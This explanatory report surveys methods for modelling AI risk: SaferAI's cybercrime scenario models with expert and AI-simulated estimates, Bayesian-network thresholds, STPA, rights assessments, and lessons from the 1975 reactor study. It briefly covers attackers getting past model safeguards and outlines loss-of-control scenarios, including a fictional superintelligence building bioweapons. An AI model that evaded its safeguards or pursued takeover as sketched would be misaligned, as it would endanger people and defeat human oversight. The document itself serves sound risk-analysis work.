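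The baseline describes attackers who have no AI, or whose AI is too weak to help. For the cyber models, Murray and colleagues took figures from government agencies, police, security companies and news reports, mostly from the two or three years before the study, when few attackers relied on AI. The data have large gaps because victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations and attackers say little about failed attempts.

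An outside specialist reviewed each baseline. To test whether such a review catches mistakes, Murray and colleagues took a scenario with 12 probabilities, replaced three of them and the reasons for them with false ones, and gave it to one reviewer.

| Step | Genuine estimate (range) | False estimate (range) | Reviewer's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious software | 50% (20–90%) | 85% (60–95%) | A little high; perhaps 60% (40–80%) |
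| Gaining administrator rights | 70% (25–90%) | 90% (50–98%) | A little high |
| Collecting files | 90% (75–95%) | 25% (10–40%) | Not a significant obstacle for attackers |

The reviewer objected to all three false estimates, each time toward the genuine figure. Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks. The evidence is encouraging but thin. They had warned the reviewer that the scenario might contain false values, which would make anyone read more suspiciously. They also published only the reactions to the false estimates, so readers can't tell how many of the nine genuine ones looked wrong to the reviewer too. And two of the three false best guesses fall within the range given for the genuine estimate. The genuine estimate for running malicious software was too uncertain to rule out the false one.

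### From a test score to a probability

To estimate what AI adds, the analysts need a measure of what an AI model can do. Red-teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful behaviour out of a model, and uplift studies both give richer evidence than a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks. But they cost more, and their results apply to one model and soon go out of date. The cyber study therefore relies on benchmarks. Murray and colleagues considered 24 of them and rejected most, often because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or used an AI model as the marker. They kept two:

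- Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions.
- BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.

Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which matters in phishing and many other attacks, so experts have to infer it from a model's technical skill.

An expert links scores to probabilities by answering the same question for about five benchmark tasks, from easy to hard. For each task, the expert supposes that it is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times in ten. The expert then estimates how likely a certain kind of attacker with full access to that model would be to succeed at a certain step. The answers for the extortion example might look like this.

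| Hardest task the AI model reliably solves | Chance that a group gets into the network |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 10% |
| Task 1 | 10% |
| Task 2 | 11% |
| Task 3 | 12% |
| Task 4 | 16% |
| Task 5 | 25% |

An analyst can get the estimate for a new model by finding the hardest task it solves, without consulting the experts again. If the hardest is task 3, the estimate is 12%. The last rows also provide a forecast for models that nobody has built yet.

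To save effort, the experts don't estimate AI's effect on steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time. AI could make such a step at most 1.18 times as likely to succeed (1 / 0.85), whereas it could make the 10% step up to ten times as likely to succeed.

### Getting estimates from experts

Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking specialists for numerical estimates. Nuclear safety analysts have long used it where data are scarce. SaferAI uses a version of the Delphi method called the IDEA protocol, short for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. The experts make their first estimates, discuss them as a group with a focus on the largest disagreements, and then revise them. They don't have to reach a consensus, and the analysts combine the revised estimates.

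The expert gives each estimate in four parts, in this order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a confidence between 50% and 100% that the true value lies within that range. The format is meant to reduce overconfidence. An expert who started with a best guess of 12% might give a range of only 10–14%. Considering the extremes first makes the expert more likely to notice that 30% is possible.

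Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts for the cyber study, and nine took part. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, led the discussion. The experts considered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. The scenario had ten factors with five tasks each, so every expert had to give 50 estimates per round, with ranges and reasons. Murray and colleagues estimated that one model takes up to a month of part-time work.

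The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, aren't capped at 100%. Some answers look like mistakes. One expert gave the same estimate for all five tasks, and another put a factor at a third of its baseline, which would mean that AI makes attackers much less effective.

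For the other eight scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. SaferAI's standard instructions to these simulated experts include the sentence "Historically you have been overconfident." A human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. Three of the four main factors are quantities, so these differences compound when the factors are multiplied. If the simulated experts halved the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the loss from each success, the total would be one-eighth as large. In the study, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated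 experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the totals for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

### Monte Carlo simulation

Multiplying the best guesses in the extortion example gives $118.8 million but doesn't show how uncertain that figure is. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst turns each expert's range into a probability distribution. A computer then randomly draws a value for each factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. Here are three possible draws.

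| Groups | Attempts by each | Chance of success | Loss from each success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 12 | 2.5% | $0.9 million | $56.7 million |
| 230 | 14 | 2% | $1.0 million | $64.4 million |
| 260 | 18 | 4% | $1.3 million | $243.4 million |

The average is $121.5 million, nearly twice the middle value, because several factors happened to be high in the same draw. After 10,000 draws, the analyst can count how many totals exceed a given amount. If 900 exceed $200 million, the result is a 9% probability that the expected yearly loss is above that amount.

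That is different from a 9% chance of losing more than $200 million in a particular year. Murray and colleagues describe their results as probabilities of exceeding a given amount of annual damage, but the draws represent the experts' uncertainty about the average and leave out ordinary variation from year to year. The method is therefore likely to underestimate rare disasters, which Murray and colleagues recommend modelling separately. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* lists a July 2026 report on one such disaster, a cyberattack that leaves around 100 million people in the United States without electricity for about a week. The disruption would be about 10,000 times greater than in any recorded cyberattack on a power grid, so ordinary losses are of little use in estimating its probability.

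For quantities such as the number of groups, the distribution has a lower limit *a*, a most likely value *m* and an upper limit *b*. Its mean is:

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If the limits are 150 and 450 groups and the most likely number is 240, the mean is 260. The mean is higher than 240 because the upper limit is further from 240 than the lower limit is.

In each draw, the computer takes all the values from the same expert. Suppose one expert expects AI to change nothing and another expects it to double all four factors. Their totals are 1 and 16 times the baseline, and the average is 8.5 times. If the computer picked an expert separately for each factor, the average would be only about 5 times (1.5⁴), and 14 of the 16 possible combinations would match neither expert's view.

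### Results from the nine cyber models

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with the best models of late 2025 and with an imagined model that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. The table shows the direction of change for the 2025 models. Attackers range from hobbyists at level 1 to the most capable states at level 5.

| Scenario | Attackers' level | Expected yearly loss with the best AI of late 2025 |
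|---|---|---|
| Phishing and email fraud | 1 | Higher, with the largest increase |
| Data theft using bought passwords | 2 | Higher |
| Stealing access to sell to other criminals | 2 | Higher |
| Overloading a victim's systems | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against small companies | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against large companies | 3 | Lower |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure | 4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure | 4 | Higher |
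| Espionage | 5 | Lower |

The estimated risks were significantly higher still with the imagined model. The simulated experts attributed the large increase in phishing risk to AI's ability to write personalized emails and gather information about their recipients.

Surprisingly, better tools reduce the expected loss in two scenarios. The simulated experts argued that the AI of 2025 could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the reduction probably comes from the arithmetic, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Suppose the baseline for the number of groups runs from 150 to 600, with 200 most likely, and the range with AI runs from 180 to 240, with 210 most likely. The most likely value rises by 10, but the mean falls from 258 to 210.

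The study used Shapley values, a technique from game theory for dividing a shared result between contributors, to find which factors mattered most. When factors multiply, each one's share is the logarithm of its increase divided by the logarithm of the total increase. In the extortion example, the number of attempts and the chance of success each account for 37% of the increase (log 1.5 / log 2.97), the number of groups for 17% and the loss from each success for 9%. No single factor dominated across all nine cyber models, and the number of attempts by each attacker was never the most important. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

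Murray and colleagues report each increase with a range covering the middle half of the simulated totals. For the human experts' estimates, the average was above that range because a minority of very high totals pulled it up, and more than three-quarters of the totals were below the average. Murray and colleagues present the sizes of the increases as illustrations and advise against using the exact figures in decisions. The comparisons between scenarios and factors are more useful, although simulated experts produced most of them.

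The study also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that attackers get past the model's safeguards. If that chance were 20% in the extortion example, the expected loss would be 0.2 × $118.8 million + 0.8 × $40 million, or about $55.8 million. AI would account for $15.8 million of that loss, instead of $78.8 million.

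The scores behind these results are more than a year old. In 2025, the best models solved 55–60% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. Models have improved so much since then that Cybench is probably saturated by now, meaning the best models solve nearly all of it. It is harder to tell whether BountyBench is saturated, because its scores started so low. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues describe saturation as a growing problem for benchmarks generally.

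Saturation undermines a method that depends on a model's score. Once a model solves task 5 in the extortion example, the estimate stays at 25% even if later models are more capable. The analysts would then need harder tasks, and the experts would have to make new estimates for them.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, with arrows from each variable to those it directly influences. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that influence it. When an analyst enters evidence about one variable, software recalculates the probabilities of the others.

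Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a new AI model can plan a break-in by itself. They have a test that is positive for 80% of models with this ability and for 30% of models without it. Out of 100 such models, 20 would have the ability, and 16 of those would test positive. Of the 80 without it, 24 would also test positive. So 16 of the 40 positive results would be correct:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.16 / 0.40 = 40%

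A positive test doubles the probability, but the model still more likely than not lacks the ability.

Now suppose the ability influences losses, so the chance of extortion costing companies more than $100 million in a year is 50% if the model has the ability and 10% if it doesn't. The software can then calculate how the test result changes the chance of such losses.

| Evidence | Chance that the model has the ability | Chance of losses over $100 million |
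|---|---|---|
| No test | 20% | 18% |
| One negative test | 7% | 13% |
| One positive test | 40% | 26% |
| Two positive tests with independent errors | 64% | 36% |

The last row depends on the two tests being independent. If the second test used the same tasks as the first and made the same mistakes, it would add no information, and the probability would stay at 40%. A network can represent this dependence by including a common influence on both tests.

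Analysts can also reason from effects to causes. If losses exceeded $100 million and nobody had tested the model, the chance that the model had the ability would rise from 20% to 56% (0.10 / 0.18).

### Using a network to set a risk threshold

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks to turn companies' capability thresholds into measurable limits on risk. In their example, a developer could promise to hold back any model with more than a 25% chance of losses over $100 million. The developer could release the model before testing, when that chance is 18%, but would have to hold it back after one positive test, which would raise the chance above 25%.

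Most companies' thresholds for cyberattacks, like those for weapons, contain no figures, but Jackson and colleagues found a few exceptions. The AI developer Magic included among its thresholds a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks for a skilled attacker. A 2023 draft of OpenAI's framework proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an attacker's productivity on key tasks, but OpenAI later removed that measure. Murray and colleagues contrast AI with aviation, where the US regulator limits failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to less than one per billion flight hours.

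To build a network, Jackson and colleagues would break a threshold into variables and then look for evidence on each. Where data are scarce, they can treat an expert's estimate as a number of observations, depending on the expert's confidence. Suppose an expert thinks employees will open 30% of a certain kind of AI-written email, and the analysts count this as ten observations. A field study then finds that employees opened 20 of 40. The combined estimate is (3 + 20) / (10 + 40), or 46%. The expert's opinion matters less as the data accumulate.

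Jackson and colleagues use phishing as an example. Whether an employee opens a malicious message depends on variables for the attacker, such as how well AI writes, and for the defender, such as email filtering. They cite an experiment in which people clicked on links in 54% of AI-generated messages, about the same as for messages from human experts, and in 12% of traditional ones. The experimenters also found that an AI model could detect 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms.

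If both results held in an ordinary office, the filter would let through 2.75% of the AI-generated messages, and employees would click on about 1.5% of all those sent, compared with 12% for traditional messages with no filter. A threshold based only on how persuasive the messages are would not account for the filter's effect.

Jackson and colleagues offer their network as an illustration and don't propose a numerical limit. In their view, society has to decide how much risk is intolerable, and this can't be determined using statistics.

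### How do the two approaches differ?

| | SaferAI's scenario models | Jackson and colleagues' threshold networks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One kind of attack, attacker and target | A level of risk that would be intolerable |
| Main result | Expected yearly loss, with a range | Probability of having crossed the limit |
| Evidence about AI | Scores on two benchmarks | Tests, incidents, research and expert opinion |
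| Defences | Stay as they were in the baseline | Can change, as variables in the network |
| Progress | Nine models with estimates | An illustrative network |

The methods overlap more than the table shows. Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because simulation typically needs historical data, but SaferAI runs its simulations largely on expert estimates. Analysts can also use both methods together, because Monte Carlo simulation is a way to calculate with uncertain numbers and a Bayesian network is a way to arrange the variables. SaferAI uses both, since each of its cyber models is a simple Bayesian network.

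SaferAI's simple networks contain the probability that each step in an attack succeeds given that the previous step did. Analysts can use these probabilities to calculate the chance that the whole attack succeeds but, as Murray and colleagues point out, not to work backwards from success at one step to the probability of success at another.

A richer network needs many more estimates. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no influences needs estimates for eight combinations of those influences, and one with ten needs 1,024. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson and colleagues including SaferAI staff, lists this growth among the main limitations of the threshold approach. Nine experts needed weeks to supply the estimates for one of SaferAI's simpler models, so a large threshold network would probably have to rely on rough figures or simulated experts for many of its estimates.

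Each approach could fill a gap in the other. The network above needs someone to supply the 50% and 10% chances of losses over $100 million, and a scenario model is a better source for them than a guess. The network lets analysts update the scenario model's estimate using evidence other than benchmark scores. If police reported that the number of extortion groups was falling, or a company found that its filters were stopping most attacks, the analysts could revise the estimate without spending another month consulting the experts.

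## What if the harm has no single chain of events?

SaferAI's method suits extortion because a criminal has to get into the network, reach the data and make the company pay, in that order. Other harms build up over years or come from many systems reacting to one another, so it isn't obvious where a chain of events would start. Chin applied the same template to six catastrophic risks, and the results show which of them fit it.

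### Six risks on one template

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A model with the relevant capabilities | Someone releases an agent | Mass injury and death |
| Cyberattack | A model that can attack computer systems | Someone carries out an attack | Damaged infrastructure, disrupted supply chains, more international conflict |
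| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
| Gradual loss of control | AIs with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | Humans lose autonomy |
| Environmental harm | Energy-hungry data centres | Use of carbon-intensive energy grows | Environmental damage |
| Geopolitical conflict | An unstable international situation | Almost anything | War |

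The biological and cyber rows are easy to expand into sequences of events. In Chin's biological scenario, a developer releases an AI tool for designing biological agents, and an attacker uses it to design, produce and release one. Safeguards can limit the tool at the start or contain the outbreak at the end. Sudden loss of control also follows a clear sequence, but Chin took that scenario from a work of fiction. Writers who worry about this risk mostly argue that disaster is the default result of building a superintelligence, and focus less on the steps that would lead to it.

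Environmental harm has no single triggering event, because emissions add up continuously. An event tree therefore can't model it, but the emissions can still be calculated. For example, a hypothetical data centre that uses a billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, at 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, emits 400,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

Geopolitical conflict is the hardest case. Chin has trouble even identifying the hazard, because an unstable world is already undesirable, whereas a capable model may do a lot of good. The event could be any minor incident that escalates, so an assessor can't estimate its probability or put a barrier in front of it.

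Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions, which help explain these differences. The table gives three of the six risks.

| Dimension | Question | Weapons | Gradual loss of control | Geopolitical conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does someone mean to cause harm? | Yes | No | No |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something harmful, or fail at something useful? | Succeeds | Varies | Varies |
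| Entity | Do humans or AIs cause the harm? | Humans | Varies | Varies |
| Polarity | Does it come from one agent or from several interacting? | One | Several | Varies |
| Linearity | Does cause lead straight to effect, or are there feedback loops and cascades? | Linear | Non-linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Does harm stay mostly with those involved, or spill over to others? | Stays | Stays | Spills over |
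| Order | Is the harm a direct effect or a reaction to one? | Direct | Varies | Reaction |

Each answer comes with suggested measures, such as customer checks for intentional misuse and traditional risk techniques for linear risks.

Some of the answers are debatable. A released pathogen would infect people who had nothing to do with the attack, so the harm from weapons hardly "stays" with those involved. Chin classes environmental harm as linear, although a warming climate has feedback loops. For gradual loss of control, Chin writes in the text that competency varies but lists the AI as competent in the summary table. Chin admits that the dimensions are subjective, that each pathway is only one scenario for its risk, and that none has a probability or a severity. Drawing a path for most of these risks does not show that harm would follow it.

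### Why loops, slow change and interacting agents cause trouble

A loop could form even in the hospital with the medication assistant. Suppose managers see that pharmacists are reporting fewer errors, conclude that the assistant has improved, and give each pharmacist more orders to check. With less time for each order, the pharmacists miss more errors and report fewer, so the managers give them even more orders.

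If the share of errors that pharmacists miss starts at 5% and grows by half each year, it reaches about 25% after four years, and overdoses rise from 4.9 to about 25 in a million orders. The assistant still makes as many errors as before, but the number pharmacists catch falls from 950 to about 750 a year, which looks like progress.

A fault tree can include the 25% figure, if someone knows it, but not the process that produces it. An analyst who worked back from "the pharmacist misses the error" would reach "too little time", then "managers think errors are rare", then "pharmacists report few errors", and then "the pharmacist misses the error" again.

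An ordinary Bayesian network can't contain a loop either, because it gets the probability of each combination by multiplying every variable's probability given the variables that influence it. Suppose managers' trust and pharmacists' checking influence each other:

| Combination | Chance of this trust, given the checking | Chance of this checking, given the trust | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust, light checking | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
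| Low trust, light checking | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| High trust, careful checking | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Low trust, careful checking | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

The four products should add up to 1, since one of the combinations must be true, but they add up to 1.49. Analysts can avoid this problem by giving each month its own variables, so that trust in January affects checking in February, which affects trust in March. This turns the loop into a long chain, but it also makes the network larger and requires someone to estimate how fast each influence works.

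Slow change is a problem even without a loop. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, set aside fault trees, event trees and bow-ties partly because these methods assume an identifiable triggering event, which gradual loss of control may not have. They also reject numerical pathways for loss of control because there is no accepted way to divide it into steps, no such catastrophe has happened, and tests of how models tend to behave are immature. They therefore disagree with Murray and colleagues, who expected SaferAI's method to extend to loss of control, although one of Carlucci's co-authors works at SaferAI.

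Carlucci and colleagues' point about missing triggers is stronger than their claim that trees trace accidents to failures of individual parts. That claim goes a little too far, because trees can also include human actions, such as staff overriding an alarm, and Barrett and Baum's tree for superintelligence consists largely of conditions.

Interacting agents can cause harm that none of them would cause alone. Chin's example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share indices fell and recovered in less than half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion. Investigators found that one very large sale had set off selling by high-speed trading algorithms. The market had been moving to automated trading for years. An event tree could start with the large sale, but it would need a branch for every way the algorithms might react to one another. Koessler and Schuett similarly consider bow-ties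 unsuitable for analysing competition between AI companies because these diagrams ignore interactions between causes.

### STPA, step by step

In 2014, a reactor at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, exploded during a restart. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) uses the accident to show how a disaster can happen even when the safety equipment works. An automatic system shut off flow to the flare, which disposes of waste gas, to keep liquid out of it. This worked as intended, but it also trapped gas in the reactor, and the pressure rose until the reactor burst. Everyone believed that the catalyst couldn't react with the liquid used to warm the reactor. That had been true of the original catalyst, but its composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

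Leveson therefore treats risk as depending on how well controls keep a system within safe limits, rather than on the probability of failures. Leveson's method based on this idea, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps.

**Losses and hazards.** Analysts list the losses that stakeholders want to prevent, such as a patient's death. They then list the hazards, which STPA defines more narrowly than usual, as states of the system that could lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. An example is "an order for a tenfold dose is active". Analysts also draw a boundary around what they can control. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) give the example of a company repairing a roof, which can put up fences on that roof but not on the neighbour's.

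Next, analysts draw the **control structure**, a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives. Each controller also has a "process model", its beliefs about the process. Here are two of the hospital's control loops.

| Controller | Control action | Feedback | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | Approves or rejects a draft | The draft and the patient's record | The assistant rarely gets a dose wrong |
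| Managers | Set each pharmacist's workload | The number of errors that pharmacists report | Fewer reports mean fewer errors |

**Unsafe control actions.** Analysts go through each control action and ask how it could lead to a hazard. There are four basic possibilities:

- Nobody takes the action when it is needed: the pharmacist doesn't reject a tenfold dose.
- Someone takes it when it is unsafe: the pharmacist rejects a high dose that the patient needs.
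- It comes at the wrong time: the pharmacist rejects the dose after a nurse has given it.
- It lasts too long or stops too soon: extra checks after a software update end before anyone knows whether the update is safe.

Finally, analysts identify **loss scenarios**, which explain why each unsafe action might happen. The pharmacist misses the tenfold dose for lack of time. The managers set the workload too high because their feedback counts only the errors that pharmacists find, rather than all the errors the assistant makes. Nobody has broken a rule and no equipment has failed. The remedy is feedback that shows how often pharmacists miss errors, such as the share of deliberately planted errors that get through.

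A good analyst could have found this loop without STPA. But STPA, unlike a fault tree, requires the analyst to write down what the managers know and how they know it.

The best evidence for STPA that Leveson cites is a comparison at a fertiliser plant. One expert team used HAZOP, an older method that looks for deviations from normal operation, and another used STPA. Neither team knew that the plant had later had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed a valve problem that contributed to the fire. The STPA team found the problem with less than half the people and time. The comparison covered only one plant and did not test STPA against a fault tree. Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist. Koessler and Schuett suggest that STPA may find different causes rather than more of them, and advise AI companies to start with the simpler bow-tie.

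### What happens when analysts apply STPA to AI?

Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three systems: a Dutch tool that warns doctors of blood infections in premature babies, a Canadian algorithm that sets insulin doses automatically, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They spoke to developers or users of each system and drew nine control diagrams covering both development and use.

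The steps needed only modest adaptation. Besides deaths and injuries, the list of losses included privacy, money, reputation and, for the artists, creativity and diversity. The unsafe control actions fell into three groups: malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and bad communication between teams. One recurring problem was that the people who built a model could not send feedback to the people who had collected its data.

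Drawing the diagrams also raised the question of whether the infection warning is feedback to doctors or control over them. It is feedback if they may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the software controls them, and responsibility for a wrong alarm looks quite different.

The study shows that STPA can be used on AI systems, but Rismani and colleagues didn't compare it with another method on the same systems or check whether the hazards later occurred, so the study doesn't show that STPA works better than the alternatives. An earlier study by Rismani, Delos Santos and Moon (2023), *Beyond the ML Model*, found that failure mode and effects analysis could also uncover social and ethical risks in image generators. STPA's results also depend on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures from the same documents,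 and value the method for making those judgements open to inspection. STPA also doesn't estimate likelihood because it is a worst-case analysis, as *RL-STPA* (2026) points out.

More fundamentally, STPA needs a controller. Chin recommends it for non-linear risks, but no one is in charge of an arms race or of an economy that gradually stops needing workers. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) stress in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that a system can create a hazard even when every AI in it works exactly as trained. But their framework covers a simple control system, and they leave multiple AI agents and systems with no single controller for later work. STPA therefore handles the hospital's loop much better than the risks Chin most needs it for.

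### Harms to rights and fairness

Some harms have a clear causal path but no agreed measure of severity. Suppose a city can choose between two tools for assessing 10,000 welfare applications, 1,000 of which come from a minority group. All the applicants are eligible.

| | Wrongly refused, minority group | Wrongly refused, everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 10 (1%) | 90 (1%) | 100 |
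| Tool B | 50 (5%) | 10 (0.1%) | 60 |

Tool B makes fewer mistakes, but a member of the minority is 45 times as likely as anyone else to suffer one. Adding up the unpaid benefits would favour B and hide the discrimination. A city could put a price on discrimination, but the result would then depend on a figure that the people affected might well reject.

STPA partly avoids this problem because analysts can list unfairness as a separate loss, as *E-LENS* (2025) does, without converting it into money or deaths. They still have to decide which losses to list, which is a reason to ask people outside the project.

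De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, carried out an STPA of software that applies coded legal rules to help caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare. They worked with eight people from the city government, civil society organisations and the ombudsman's office, which handles complaints from citizens. Six of the eight annotated maps of the system, and the researchers used the annotated maps in the analysis.

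One of the resulting scenarios starts with out-of-date personal data, a problem that someone from the ombudsman's office raised. A caseworker trusts the software because it "implements the law", and wrongly refuses a citizen's application. The citizen complains, but the city may handle each complaint separately, so nobody notices a pattern and the developer never corrects the fault. De Troya and colleagues constructed this scenario and did not find an actual case of it. They conclude that the city's public register of algorithms would not have revealed it.

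The city had already done a fundamental rights assessment. The register listed the assessment but not its findings. When the researchers obtained the document, the answer to a question about error rates was that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached". The assessment was also meant to involve citizens and civil society, but the city lacked the capacity to arrange this.

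The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a more general method, called HUDERIA, for assessing effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It grew out of a 2021 proposal that combined this kind of analysis with stakeholder consultation, as The Embassy of Good Science's *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* explains. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* describes the method and its COBRA resources, which help assessors map a system's design, setting and use. Assessors also write a plan to reduce the risks they find.

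The Council of Europe (2026) says HUDERIA builds on established human-rights concepts of risk. Under the UN's principles for business, for example, severity depends on how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and how fully it can be put right. Judging these separately would show the city in the welfare example the trade-offs between its two tools, though it would still have to choose. Tool B affects fewer people, but its discrimination is grave in itself, and a quick appeal would make either tool's mistakes easier to repair.

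Such assessments are better than pathway models at establishing what counts as harm, and to whom. However, they do not replace tracing how the harm comes about, and they depend on people taking part. HUDERIA is voluntary, and there is little experience of using the COBRA resources because the Council's governments approved them only in February 2026 (Council of Europe, *HUDERIA Model*, 2026). Consultation also has limits. The Dutch study involved only people who work on behalf of welfare applicants, not the applicants themselves, and the ombudsman's staff felt that a system map could not convey the human story.

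### What can a map without numbers do?

Defenders of causal maps can reply that a map doesn't need probabilities to show where to intervene. In the hospital, planting test errors would correct the managers' beliefs whether the pharmacists' miss rate was growing by 50% a year or by 5%. For gradual loss of control, Chin's map suggests that stopping the hazard is unrealistic because people want capable AI. It also suggests that the better opportunities come later, in how society adopts AI and whether displaced workers can meet their basic needs. For geopolitical conflict, most useful measures are diplomatic, and an AI developer that looked only at its own model would miss them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* similarly argues that the expertise to prevent harm often lies outside the companies that build the models.

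This reply works well when one link is clearly weak and easy to fix, but it is less helpful when loops have opposing effects. As the hospital's pharmacists miss more errors, more patients receive overdoses, and nurses report some of them. Those reports may alarm the managers into reducing the workload again. A map would show both loops, but not whether the managers would react after five overdoses or after fifty. To find out, the hospital would have to measure how quickly ward reports reach the managers and how many it takes to change their minds.

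## How far can the resulting estimates be trusted?

A single step in a risk model, such as how often pharmacists miss an error, is much easier to check than the overall estimate for a rare disaster. SaferAI has not yet compared even its cybercrime models with real losses, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare a model with. The closest thing to a test comes from nuclear power, where analysts made the same kind of calculation fifty years ago and an accident soon followed.

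### The 1975 reactor study and Three Mile Island

The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the US nuclear regulator, who asked before the study began, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The same question could be asked about AI risk modelling today.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took 60 people three years. The team, led by MIT nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, analysed two plants in detail and extended the results to 100. They estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and a person's yearly chance of dying in an accident at any of the 100 plants at 1 in 5 billion. They thought the probabilities could be wrong by a factor of 5 either way, and the estimated numbers of deaths by a factor of 4.

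Operating experience could not confirm the core-melt figure. Commercial reactors of this kind had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt, but the chance of that would still have been 37% (0.995²⁰⁰) if the true rate had been 1 in 200 per reactor-year, a hundred times the estimate. The estimate therefore depended on the trees, on data about parts such as valves and pipes, and on engineers' judgement.

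After complaints from Congress, the regulator appointed seven reviewers, including earlier critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the method sound and recommended using it more widely where the data were adequate. They couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds were "greatly understated". They thought the study's factor of 5 was too small but didn't offer a replacement. They blamed limited data, poor statistics and a weak treatment of failures that share a cause. They also found the study so hard to follow that outsiders could not review it properly.

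Defenders of Rasmussen's estimates disputed the direction of the error more than its size. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argues that the average estimate was probably 12 times too high, which would make reactors safer than Rasmussen's team thought. But it also finds that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

In January 1979, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, cooling water escaped, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error mattered more than the large pipe breaks that worried regulators most. Lewis and colleagues had complained in 1978 that the regulator's priorities didn't reflect this finding. However, Bartel (2016)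 points out in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* that the team had not identified the specific sequence of events at Three Mile Island, in which operators misread their instruments and turned off pumps they needed. The plant's design also differed from those the team had analysed.

The accident is good evidence for the study's ranking of dangers but much weaker evidence about the probability. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of a melt in 500 reactor-years is about 2.5%. Either the estimate was too low or the industry was unlucky, and one accident isn't enough to tell which. A 1990 study of five plants, with 15 more years of data, reached similar results and found the plants somewhat safer. That is reassuring, but the 1990 study was also a model and used much the same method.

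AI analysts work under worse conditions than Rasmussen's team did in several respects. Rasmussen's team could borrow failure rates from valves in other industries, and they knew how the parts of a reactor were connected. A reactor also stays much the same for decades, so experience accumulates, whereas a developer may replace an AI model within months. AI analysts must also account for criminals who look for the weakest safeguard, while a valve failure isn't deliberate. Their one advantage is that they can run a model thousands of times in a test environment, which reactor analysts can't do with meltdowns.

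### Steps that fail together

The hospital's fault tree gave a rate of 4.9 overdoses per million orders, assuming that pharmacists miss 5% of the assistant's wrong doses. If the pharmacists come to rely on the dose alarm and miss half of the wrong doses, the rate rises tenfold to 49 per million, even though the assistant and the alarm work as before.

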